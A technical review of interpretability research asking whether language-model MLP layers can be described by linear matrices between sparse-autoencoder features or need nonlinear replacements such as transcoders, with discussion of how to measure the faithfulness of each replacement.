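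Suppose that each weight in a fixed matrix equals the average slope and that the slope varies independently of the input feature's activation. If the slope's standard deviation is a quarter of its average, the mean squared error is about 6% of the mean squared contribution. If it is half the average, the error is 20%. Errors in separate contributions can partly cancel, so an output feature that depends equally on many input features would have a smaller relative error than one that depends on a single input feature. If large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, though, the remaining error could be large compared with the output.

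These ratios are a rough guide. The ratio of two medians can differ from the median ratio, and a few pairs with large slopes may behave quite differently from the typical pair. Half of the pairs in Pythia-160M also had at most two observations, and a standard deviation computed from so few values tends to be too low. For normally distributed slopes, two observations give on average 56% or 80% of the true standard deviation, depending on whether the formula divides by n or n − 1.

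The statistics also cover only tokens where both features are active, but a fixed weight has to work whenever the input feature is active, including on tokens where the output feature should be zero. The SAEs were Jacobian SAEs, which make the layer look more linear than ordinary SAEs do. All three problems could make a fixed matrix look better than it is.

The slopes vary too much for a fixed weight to give the exact effect of one feature on another in a particular text, but they are steady enough to help explain why Riggs and colleagues found that a matrix predicted most features in Pythia-70M nearly as well as a small neural network. The average error can be small even when a weight is off by a quarter on a typical token.

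### Between one matrix and many

Averaging the slopes over many inputs gives a fixed matrix. In the product example, both slopes average 2, the same as the weights in the best fit with a constant, 2a + 2b − 4. Without the constant, the averaged slopes would predict 12 at a = b = 3, where the product is 9. Averaging also hides which contexts a connection matters in. For the dictionary feature in GELU-2L, the developers of MLP linearisation averaged gradients over the 100 texts that activated it most. Of the 200 tokens that this average ranked highest, 119 were also in the top 200 for a single text.

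*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages slopes for a much longer stretch of a network, from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the last. According to the paper, slopes from a single prompt mix a representation's general effect with its particular use in that context. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer, which translates the stream into a ranked list of words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these lists are often readable, except in roughly the first third of the layers, where they are mostly noise. The readable lists suggest that averaged slopes retain useful information, though this is a lower standard than predicting the values of output features.

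Balogh used a fixed matrix for some tokens in GPT-2 and the full MLP layer for the rest. A small classifier selected between them based on the layer's input. It could send 25% to 56% of tokens through the matrix while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Whether a word needed the full layer depended on its context. A separate matrix for every token may therefore be unnecessary in these models, at least for predicting text.

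### Gated layers in larger models

The gated layers in open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen need a different formula:

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If σ(W_gate x) stays fixed at its value for the current input, everything else is linear, and the layer becomes the matrix

M(x) = W_down diag(σ(W_gate x)) W_up

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extends this method to a whole model by also freezing the nonlinear parts of attention and normalisation. The resulting matrices reproduce the final output with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden applied the method to models from several families, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B.

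This near-perfect match is weaker evidence of linearity than it may seem, because one can write almost any function as its input times a factor that depends on the input, by dividing its output by its input. Swish, a common choice for σ, multiplies z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = 2 the factor is 0.88, so freezing it gives 0.88z, which is exact at that point. At z = 1 the frozen version gives 0.88, while the true value is 0.73. Golden notes that the matrices are accurate only at the exact input that produced them and can be very different a short distance away.

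A matrix computed from one text can also carry that text's content into another. Golden took a matrix computed from a phrase about the Golden Gate and mixed its output into Qwen 3 8B as the model continued "Here is a painting of the". The model then described the Golden Gate Bridge. Much of what such a matrix contains is therefore specific to its source text, so it is a poor candidate for a general description of the layer.

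The gated formula limits how the matrix M(x) can change. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) describes a gated layer's hidden units as a mixture of rank-1 linear maps, each with a single input direction and a single output direction. Each neuron adds one such map to M(x), and only the strength of that map varies with the input.

But each neuron's strength also depends on x, so gated layers contain the product from the earlier example by design. Suppose a neuron's entries in W_gate x and W_up x are g and u. When g is well above zero, σ(g) is close to g and the neuron computes roughly gu. Its slope with respect to x is then g times its row of W_up plus u times its row of W_gate. This slope points along the sum of the two rows when u = g, and along the W_up row minus the W_gate row when u = −g.

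*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds both cases in Gemma 3 4B. In one neuron from layer 22, g was positive for most activations, while u was positive about as often as it was negative. Across 300 neurons from three layers, the input directions that produced strong activations clustered around W_up + W_gate and W_up − W_gate. Averaging the slopes of such a neuron would largely cancel the W_gate part, leaving a matrix that is wrong in both cases. A matrix between SAE features could still work if the two directions correspond to separate input features that rarely occur together, because each feature would then have its own weight.

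## The view that the model needs a nonlinear part

A connection matrix can map one feature to another, merge features and subtract one from another, but it cannot make the effect of one feature depend on whether another is present. If an MLP layer is useful to the model mainly because of such dependence, the matrix misses the part most worth explaining. This can happen even when the average error is low, because rare combinations of features add very little to that average. The alternative is to give the replacement a nonlinear part and try to make that part readable.

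### A hidden layer between the two SAEs

Riggs and colleagues found that their fitted MLP, Q ReLU(Pu), predicted the features that W handled badly in Pythia-70M, so they looked at which texts activated its hidden units. They could barely interpret the units in layer 3, but in layer 1, surprisingly, about 80% of the units each seemed to respond to a single concept.

Riggs and colleagues then treated the hidden layer as an SAE in its own right and put an L1 penalty on its activations as well as on the weights. In layer 1, they chose a penalty that left about 25 of roughly 3,000 hidden units active at a time. In layers 3 to 5, the 30 most active units of the unpenalised version all responded to the outlier-feature tokens, compared with 10% in the penalised version. They reasoned that outlier features activate on the same tokens, so merging them into fewer units lowers the penalty. The penalty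 did not clearly make the units easier to interpret.

They suspected that the hidden units needed a bias, and there is a good reason to think so. SAE activations are never negative, so a hidden unit with only positive weights and no bias never receives a negative input. Its ReLU then does nothing, and the unit is just another weighted sum. With a bias, the unit has a threshold, as in an example that Riggs and colleagues give:

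h = ReLU(2.1u₁ + 1.5u₂ − 4)

If both features have an activation of 3 whenever they are present, either one is enough to activate h, so h computes "u₁ or u₂". If they have an activation of 1.5, neither is enough alone but both together are, so h computes "u₁ and u₂". A reader who knows only the weights cannot tell which of these functions h computes.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues leave out the input SAE and let the hidden layer read the residual stream directly. Their transcoder computes

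z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

These are the equations of a ReLU SAE, except that the target is the MLP layer's output instead of x. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc) and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec).

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, along with SAEs on the MLP layer's output. They put each one into the model and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens. For the same number of active features, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. The SAEs were at some disadvantage because their learning rate was chosen for transcoders. But they also had the easier task, since an SAE only has to compress the output vector it is given, while a transcoder has to compute that vector from the layer's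 input.

Dunefsky and colleagues judged a shuffled mix of 50 transcoder features and 50 input SAE features by hand, all from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to mean much. The kinds of feature differed more, as 16 of the interpretable SAE features responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with only 6 of the interpretable transcoder features. This may be because an input SAE has to represent the current token whether or not the MLP layer uses it.

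The main attraction of transcoders is that they separate what is fixed from what varies with the text. If feature j belongs to an earlier layer's transcoder and feature i to a later one, the direct contribution of j to i on a given token is

zⱼ (dⱼ · eᵢ)

where dⱼ is the decoder vector of j and eᵢ is the encoder vector of i. The dot product is the same for every text, and only the activation zⱼ changes. With a dot product of 0.4 and an activation of 5, feature j adds 2 to the input of feature i. This resembles a weight in W multiplied by an activation, but the connection runs from one layer to another, and the nonlinearity sits inside each feature.

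In one test of this method, Dunefsky and colleagues picked a random feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small and tried to work out its meaning without seeing any text that activated it. They found that features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket contributed strongly to it, and guessed that it responded to semicolons inside citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The texts that activated it most confirmed the guess.

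A second case involved prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable transcoder features in layer 10 and set the rest to zero. A handful of features restored most of the model's performance, far fewer than the number of neurons needed to do the same. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the probability of all years about equally. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer's performance.

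### The connection matrix as a transcoder

Transcoders and connection matrices are more alike than they look. With W in the layer's place and an SAE on either side, the replacement computes

u = τ(Ex + e)

MLP(x) ≈ D′Wu + d′

This is a transcoder with E as its encoder and D′W as its decoder. E learned to reconstruct x and stays frozen while researchers fit W, whereas an ordinary transcoder's encoder is trained to help predict the layer's output.

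Requiring the decoder to have the form D′W hardly restricts it unless a penalty makes W sparse. An output SAE has many more feature directions than the stream has dimensions, so these directions normally span the whole space, and any decoder can be written as D′W for some dense W. Infinitely many choices of W give the same decoder. With the SAEs that Farnik and colleagues trained for Pythia-410M, D′W would have about 67 million entries, while W would have 4.3 billion.

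The frozen encoder matters more. The neuron ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1) is again an example, where each feature is either 0 or 1 and the neuron is active only when both are present. If the two features' directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a transcoder can reproduce the neuron with a single feature whose encoder vector is the sum of the two directions and whose bias is −1. With the encoder frozen, W can use only u₁ and u₂, and no weighted sum of them is right in every case. W could reproduce the neuron if the input SAE had a third feature for the pair. A sparsity penalty can favour such a feature when the pair is common, since one active feature then replaces two, but SAE training doesn't favour it merely because the MLP layer responds to the pair.

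The dispute between the linear and nonlinear views is therefore partly about where the hidden features should come from. In principle, a transcoder with the same activation rule, width and sparsity can always match the layer's output at least as well as W does, because it could use E and D′W as its matrices. Training two transcoders that differ only in whether the encoder is frozen would directly measure the size of this advantage. The comparisons by Dunefsky and colleagues don't measure this, since the SAEs they put into the model read the MLP layer's output rather than its input.

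### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, combine the two approaches by adding a dense linear term to the transcoder:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

Their reason concerns rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix's output can vary. As long as the same k features stay active, the output of a plain transcoder can change in at most k directions. With k = 32 in Pythia-410M, that is 32 directions out of 1,024. The matrix of a real MLP layer's slopes around one input usually has much higher rank, and W_skip can supply the missing directions.

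Paulo and colleagues measured how much each replacement raised the language model's loss. They also had a second language model read a description of each feature and pick out the passages that activate it. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing would give a detection score of 50%.

| Model | k | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, transcoder | Rise in loss, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder |
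|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% | 67.2% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

In Pythia-160M, plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did, unlike in the three models that Dunefsky and colleagues tested. Poor training may explain part of this, because the transcoder with 64 active features did worse than the one with 32. Skip transcoders beat SAEs in every comparison, by margins ranging from 12% in Pythia-410M to 67% in Gemma 2 2B. Their features were also easier to describe.

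These results also give the linear view some support. A sparse nonlinear model works better with a fixed matrix beside it, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that the features then don't have to copy the linear part of the layer. W_skip could be expressed in terms of SAE features, since E′W_skip D has one fixed weight for each pair of input and output features. But nothing in the training makes that matrix sparse, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting W_skip to future work. A skip transcoder therefore gives a readable account of only the part of the layer that its sparse features handle.

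### Layers that multiply features

If the missing part of the layer consists of interactions between features, another option is to write the interactions down directly. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, studies a layer with no σ at all, which multiplies two linear maps of the input entry by entry:

(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x)

Let x be a sum of feature directions, Σuⱼdⱼ. Entry i of the result is then

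Σⱼ Σₖ (W₁dⱼ)ᵢ (W₂dₖ)ᵢ uⱼuₖ

This extends the connection matrix from single input features to pairs, with a fixed weight for each pair. The product v = ab, which no fixed matrix can reproduce, needs only one neuron. With 20 active features, the sum has 210 distinct terms, including the squares. With 32,000 input features, each output feature has about 512 million possible pairs, compared with 32,000 weights in a row of W.

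Ordinary MLP layers do not decompose in this way. Sharkey points out that writing σ(z) as a factor times z doesn't help, because computing the factor requires applying σ first. In a bilinear layer, the factor is simply W₁x.

An approximation can avoid this difficulty when z is small. Near zero, GELU(z) is close to 0.5z + 0.4z², and because z is a weighted sum, its square consists of pairwise products. The approximation is accurate to about 1% at z = 0.5, but at z = 2 it gives 2.6 instead of 1.95. Belrose and Rigg's method instead fits the polynomial over the whole distribution of inputs. The quadratic that worked well for their digit-recognition network has this same pairwise form, but a language model's layers may need higher powers.

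A model with bilinear layers needs no such approximation, but it has to be trained with them from the start, so this approach doesn't help explain existing models such as Pythia and GPT-2. According to Sharkey, bilinear layers performed at least as well per parameter as ReLU or GELU layers in earlier tests on language models of about 120 million parameters, and slightly worse than the best gated layers. Whether this holds for larger models was unknown when he wrote.

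### Choosing among linear maps

A layer can also be nonlinear because it applies different linear maps in different contexts. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, build a replacement on this idea:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

Each transform has a matrix, UₜVₜ, and a gate, φ(eₜ · x − bₜ), which is zero on most tokens. With SAEs on the layer's input and output, each transform has a connection matrix, E′UₜVₜD. On each token, a few of these connection matrices, scaled by their gates, describe the layer. A single fixed matrix is the special case with one transform and a constant gate.

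On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these mixtures had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, at the same L0. However, this comparison favors the mixtures, because equal L0 does not mean an equally simple explanation. L0 counts a transform as one unit, like a transcoder feature, but the transforms had ranks from 32 to 512, so even the lowest-rank ones can read and write 32 directions at once.

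The gates were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. One transform was active on full stops, for example, and another on Spanish text. The transforms' effects were harder to understand. Lindsey and colleagues calculated the weights between SAE features through individual transforms and found them difficult to interpret, probably because of interference between features. Some transforms also looked redundant, such as a "France" transform that carried the influence of a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The researchers presented all of this work as preliminary.

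The Mixture of Decoders, the replacement proposed in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, has sparse gates too, but its linear maps act on a dense hidden layer, h:

MxD(x) = Σₙ aₙ Wₙᵀh

Learning thousands of separate full-size matrices would take too many parameters, so all the Wₙ share one decoder matrix and differ only in how they scale each coordinate of the output. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this makes a mixture of 21,490 maps no larger than a transcoder with 24,576 features. Each map still has the same rank as the shared decoder, which avoids the low-rank problem of transcoders. In GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B, the mixture preserved the model's loss better than transcoders and skip transcoders at every level of sparsity tested.

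The drawback is that h consists of ordinary dense neurons, 3,072 of them in GPT-2, as many as in the original layer. The sparse gates may be interpretable, but the neurons still perform much of the nonlinear computation and are no easier to interpret than before. The result also bears on the linear view, because during training one map came to perform a common base transformation while the others handled what was specific to each token. Skip transcoders have a similar division by design.

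### A model with known features

In ordinary language models, nobody knows the true features, so it's hard to say whether SAEs or transcoders come closer to them. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gets around this with a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each of the model's MLP layers has 8,192 ReLU neurons, and on every token only the 8 most active keep their values. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most 8 known vectors. The neurons are also easier to interpret than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell which passages activated it 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary model's neurons.

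Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and k = 8. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038. They also matched each neuron's true output vector to the most similar decoder vector in each network. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random vectors would score about 0.23 in a space of this size, so the SAE did better than chance but much worse than the transcoder. The ranking was the same with k = 4 or 16 and with two other sparsity rules.

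The transcoder's lower error is surprising, because the SAE receives as input the vector it has to reconstruct. Korznikov and colleagues explain that an SAE can reconstruct the output from convenient directions that the layer does not use. A transcoder is less able to do this because it also has to reproduce which inputs lead to which outputs.

The test suits transcoders because the layer has exactly the form of a transcoder with the same number of features. A GELU layer in Pythia may have no such sparse description. The result is also weaker evidence against the connection matrix than it seems, because if an input SAE had the same encoder and activation rule as the layer's neurons, D′W could equal the layer's output matrix and the fit would be perfect. In this model, a linear map fails only to the extent that the input SAE has the wrong features.

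In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dense layer could be a compressed version of a wide sparse one, as the case for transcoders assumes. They trained 1,024 dense neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse ones, with a normalised error of 0.078. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. Compression can therefore produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, although this does not show that Pythia's neurons arose this way.

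### What a transcoder leaves unexplained

Defenders of the connection matrix can reply that a transcoder feature identifies a computation but not the input features that led to it or the output features it produced. Finding these requires two more matrices, W_enc D for the inputs and E′W_dec for the outputs. The resulting description has the same structure as the exact formula for the layer, with transcoder features in place of neurons. A row of W directly lists the input features for an output feature.

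Researchers often trace connections from one transcoder to the next without using SAEs. These connections can also be numerous. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a way to train transcoders with a fixed, sparse set of connections between features, where all other weights are exactly zero.

Transcoders can also split one general computation into many special cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders represented addition with separate features for individual cases, such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Each feature was accurate, but together they missed the structure in how the model represents numbers. The researchers expect that covering everything a large model computes in this way would take an astronomical number of features.

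A transcoder can also produce the right output by a different mechanism from the layer's. Olah (2025) demonstrates this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and transcoders trained on random sparse inputs learned these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data identical, with a value of 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for this input that produced all three outputs together. The layer has no such unit, but the transcoder learned one because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

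The difference shows when the input changes slightly. Suppose the new feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated input, this gives the correct values of 1, 1 and 1. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the feature on its own gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, while the true values are 0.5, 1 and 1. The feature therefore has zero error on the repeated input in the training data, but its slopes there are wrong. Olah found that penalizing the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer removed the feature, though he asks readers to treat the note as low-confidence early work.

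Larger networks show signs of the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the real MLP layer in an 18-layer language model, and the match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. Olah expects the divergence to be limited, because each transcoder has to match the model's true output after a single layer. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several later layers, have more freedom to diverge. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a small model with known logic, they can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

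A connection matrix has the same problem, because its features come from an SAE trained under the same kind of sparsity pressure. If the input SAE in Olah's example used one feature for the repeated input, W would connect that feature to all three outputs and produce the same wrong slopes.

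## How to tell whether the linear map is faithful

A connection matrix is faithful if it predicts what the MLP layer does, even when someone changes the input. Riggs and colleagues measured squared error on the output features, Balogh measured perplexity, and Farnik and colleagues measured the effect of moving one feature at a time. A matrix can do well on one measure and badly on another, and much of the dispute is therefore about which measure to trust.

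### Error on each output feature

An average over all tokens makes a rare feature look easy to predict. Take the output feature from earlier that is 1 when two input features are both on and 0 otherwise, and let each input feature be on for a fraction p of tokens, independently of the other. By symmetry, the two best weights are equal. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives

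w = p/(1 + p)

and leaves an error of

p² − 2p³/(1 + p)

For p = 0.01, the best weights are about 0.0099 and their error is about 0.000098. Always predicting zero would give an error of p², or 0.0001, so the best weights reduce the error by only 2%. A hidden layer could compute this feature exactly, so the gap between W and the fitted MLP is also about 0.000098. Leaving aside the correction for the layer's scale, this gap is below the threshold of 0.001, so a purely nonlinear feature would count as linear.

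Rarer features make matters worse. At p = 0.001, W removes only 0.2% of the error, but the error itself drops to about 0.000001. A relative measure avoids this by dividing W's error by the error of always predicting zero. It reverses the ranking of the two cases discussed earlier:

| When the input features are on | Error of W | Share of the output explained | Below 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on 1% of tokens, independently | 0.000098 | 2% | yes |
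| u₁ alone, u₂ alone and both together, 1% of tokens each | 0.0033 | 67% | no |

A fair test has to measure W's error both on tokens where the output feature is active and on tokens where it should be off. In the first case, weights of 0.5 predict exactly 1 whenever both input features are on, so they have no error where the output feature is active. But they also predict 0.5 whenever just one input feature is on, which happens 198 times as often, and their overall error is about 50 times that of always predicting zero.

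Averaging over a whole layer can hide poor predictions too. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) computed the exact least-squares matrix from the raw input of every MLP layer to its raw output in GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Pythia-160M, and llama-160m, a small model with gated layers. It scored each matrix by R², the share of the output's variance that the matrix explains on held-out tokens. In layer 2 of GPT-2, R² was 0.996 for the output as a whole but only 0.16 for the median coordinate. A single direction accounts for most of the output's total variance. If such a direction held 99.5% of the variance and the matrix predicted it perfectly, the overall R² would be about 0.996 even if the matrix explained only 16% of the remaining variance.

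Layer 0 of Pythia-160M has a lower overall R², 0.92, but the median R² across its coordinates is 0.89, so the matrix W describes far more of that layer. Outliers make W look better in GPT-2 but worse in Pythia-70M, because there W predicted the outlier features badly.

The fitting method also matters. For layer 1 of GPT-2, Whipp found that a matrix trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps had an R² of about 0.25, while the exact solution had 0.95. The input varies much more in some directions than in others, and gradient descent is slow to learn the directions with less variation, so the matrix would have needed about 50,000 steps. Riggs and colleagues also trained W by gradient descent, so W might have done worse than the fitted MLP partly because it was undertrained. This problem may be smaller with SAE features than with raw activations, but nobody seems to have checked.

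The fitted MLP may also have been undertrained. Some features had a slightly lower loss under W than under the MLP, which Riggs and colleagues attributed to noise. With enough hidden units, a fully trained MLP could copy W, so it would never do noticeably worse than W on its training data.

### Loss with the matrix in the layer's place

In the comments on the post by Riggs and colleagues, readers asked for several of the missing numbers. One wanted the L0 of the SAEs and of the linear model, and the next-token loss with each inserted into Pythia-70M. The same reader asked how many tokens the losses came from and whether those tokens were held out from training. They also proposed looking closely at one text where removing the MLP output makes the model predict the wrong word, because the layer is known to matter on such a text. Another reader could not tell what shape W had.

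W predicted 78% to 99.1% of the features in a layer nearly as well as the fitted MLP did. But the post doesn't report next-token loss with W inserted, so we don't know how well Pythia-70M would then predict text.

Testing on held-out data matters most for rare features. If an output feature is active on only five training tokens, one of the thousands of input features may happen to be active on the same five. W will then connect the two, and the connection will look perfect until it is tested on new text.

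Riggs and colleagues suggested replacing the arbitrary 0.001 with a threshold based on how error affects the model, found by measuring how much noise can be added to a layer's activations before cross-entropy loss rises. The result would depend on the kind of noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes Wes Gurnee's finding that SAE reconstructions raise a model's loss more than random noise of the same size. Later work found no such difference when the noise pointed from one real activation towards another. If W's errors resemble those of an SAE, a threshold based on random noise would be too lenient.

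Inserting W also brings in the errors of both SAEs. If f(u) is the exact function from input features to output features given earlier, the total error splits into three terms:

MLP(x) − (D′Wu + d′) = [MLP(x) − D′v − d′] + D′[v − f(u)] + D′[f(u) − Wu]

The first bracket is the output SAE's reconstruction error. The second is the effect of the input SAE's reconstruction error on the output features. Only the last bracket measures nonlinearity, and it would be zero if W were exact.

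Engels and colleagues studied the errors of SAEs trained on the residual streams of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix from the activation x to the SAE's error, and it predicted 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. If the error were random noise, the matrix would predict none of it. The predictable part seems to include features that the SAE has not learned yet, and it shrinks in wider SAEs. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in wider SAEs with the same L0. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

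The real layer therefore receives information that the connection matrix W does not. If an MLP layer were exactly linear in x, but an output feature depended mostly on a direction that the input SAE misses, W would predict that feature badly and the failure would look like nonlinearity. A wider SAE might fix this if the missing direction were an unlearned feature, but not if it belonged to the part of the error that stays constant as the SAE widens.

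Riggs and colleagues compared W with the fitted MLP, which is a good comparison because both receive the same u. Any information missing from u hurts both, so the gap between them mostly reflects nonlinearity. But the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy both lose because of the missing information.

Losses at intermediate stages can separate the causes. The numbers in this table are invented:

| What replaces the MLP layer's output | Cross-entropy loss |
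|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 3.00 |
| The output SAE's reconstruction of the real output | 3.04 |
| The same, with the real layer run on the input SAE's reconstruction | 3.09 |
| The decoded prediction of W | 3.12 |
| The output's average value | 3.20 |

W raises the loss by 0.12, or 4%, while replacing the layer's output with a constant raises it by 0.20. W therefore preserves less than half of what the layer contributes, so reporting only the 4% would make the matrix look too good. Only 0.03 of the 0.12 comes from using a matrix, and the SAEs account for the rest, so blaming the whole rise on linearity would overstate the matrix's error. In a real experiment the steps may not separate this cleanly, because errors can offset each other.

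Reconstruction error is a poor guide to these losses. Whipp inserted the least-squares matrices into the models, one layer at a time:

| Model and layer | R² of the matrix | Rise in perplexity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

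In llama-160m, the matrix that explains 96% of the variance raises perplexity far more than the one that explains 56%. Errors in early layers can do more harm because every later layer builds on their output. Adding a small term with products of inputs to the matrix for layer 0 of llama-160m raised R² by only 0.002, yet reduced the rise in perplexity from 76 points to 43. Removing about 5% of the squared error therefore removed more than 40% of the rise in perplexity. A single error threshold for all layers, like the one for Pythia-70M, cannot account for such differences.

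### Matrices fitted to raw activations

Balogh skips the SAEs and predicts the MLP layer's output directly from x, so the prediction inherits no SAE error. Replacing one layer raised perplexity by anywhere from 0.38% in GPT-2 Large to 513% at layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B.

Balogh fits each matrix by ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on squared weights) on 10,000 tokens per layer, which is few for the larger models. Pythia-2.8B has a 2,560-dimensional residual stream, so each output coordinate has about four tokens per weight. For normally distributed inputs, unpenalised least squares would then have about a third more error on new text than the best possible matrix. For Pythia-160M, with 768 dimensions, the excess would be about 8%. Overfitting may therefore explain some of the measured rise in perplexity, but not the 513% rise, since a matrix fitted to the same number of tokens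 at layer 10 of the same model raised perplexity by only 1.9%.

The first layer also behaves differently from model to model. Replacing layer 0 raised perplexity by 1.77% in GPT-2 Large, 16.9% in Pythia-160M, 9.5% in Pythia-410M, 27.1% in Pythia-1B and 513% in Pythia-2.8B. Nobody would have predicted the last figure from the others, so it's risky to extrapolate from small models to larger ones, even within one family.

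Balogh's and Whipp's results for Pythia-160M are close at layer 2 but far apart at layer 0. Balogh's figures imply a rise of about 53 points at layer 2 and about 8 at layer 0, while Whipp found 56 and 52. The two used different amounts of data and different fitting methods, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap at only one layer. Both papers are single-author preprints, and a careful replication would help.

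A few tokens account for most of the increase in loss, and they are hard to predict. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh listed 221 tokens on which the matrix raised the loss by more than 0.05 on average. Balogh could test 149 of them on other Wikipedia articles, where only 47 still met the criterion and the matrix did better than the real layer on 40. Balogh attributes this to context, but chance probably contributes too, because a token needed only ten occurrences to make the list, and the increases are so skewed that one or two large ones can determine an average of ten.

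The results are more stable for whole layers. Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles. In all three models, the R² values across layers correlated with those on Wikipedia at 0.95 or more, although R² for a single layer changed by as much as 0.20.

These results neither confirm nor refute the high shares of linear features in Pythia-70M, because neither author tested that model and the results measure different things. A large rise in perplexity doesn't count against W, because a layer can be nonlinear in x and still exactly linear in the SAE features, as in the example with matching thresholds. A large rise is also compatible with a high share of linear features, since one badly predicted feature can cause most of it. A small rise may only mean that the layer contributes little.

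Older studies also had mixed results. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that a linear map left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained in the feed-forward part of BERT, an early transformer. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) found a near-perfect linear relationship, with a similarity score of 0.99, between the residual streams before and after a whole layer in models such as GPT, LLaMA and OPT.

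The second result is largely due to the residual stream, because the stream after a layer consists mostly of the stream before it. If a layer's output is a tenth as long as the stream and unrelated to it, predicting no change leaves only about 1% of the squared length unexplained. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the similarity drops when they remove this carried-over part. A test of W should therefore use only what the MLP layer adds.

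There is little evidence on single MLP layers in larger models. Whipp tested two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, where the matrix explained only 4% to 7% of the variance and predicted the median coordinate worse than a constant would. Overfitting could be part of the reason, because the matrix had 2,048 inputs and perhaps 12,000 to 24,000 training tokens. Yet inserting the replacements raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points, from 19.8. A matrix that explains very little of a layer's variance can therefore seem acceptable unless the increase in perplexity is compared with the increase from removing the layer.

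*ReplaceMe* (2025) includes that comparison for Llama 3 8B, but for whole blocks, with attention and MLP together. Removing several blocks raised perplexity from 3.11 to 2,217, and replacing them with one linear map brought it down to 21.2. The map thus undid about 71% of the increase in cross-entropy loss. Average benchmark accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.58 without the blocks and rose only to 0.62 with the map, recovering a third of the drop. The same map therefore looks quite good when judged by loss but rather poor when judged by benchmark accuracy.

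### A good fit without the same mechanism

A replacement can also give the right outputs without computing them the way the layer does, as with attention layers. Riggs and colleagues applied their method to attention, predicting the layer's output features from the input features of the current token alone. Many of the output features seemed to be linear. But with about 20 active features per token, attention at the 200th token can draw on some 4,000 active features, and W's input included only 20 of them.

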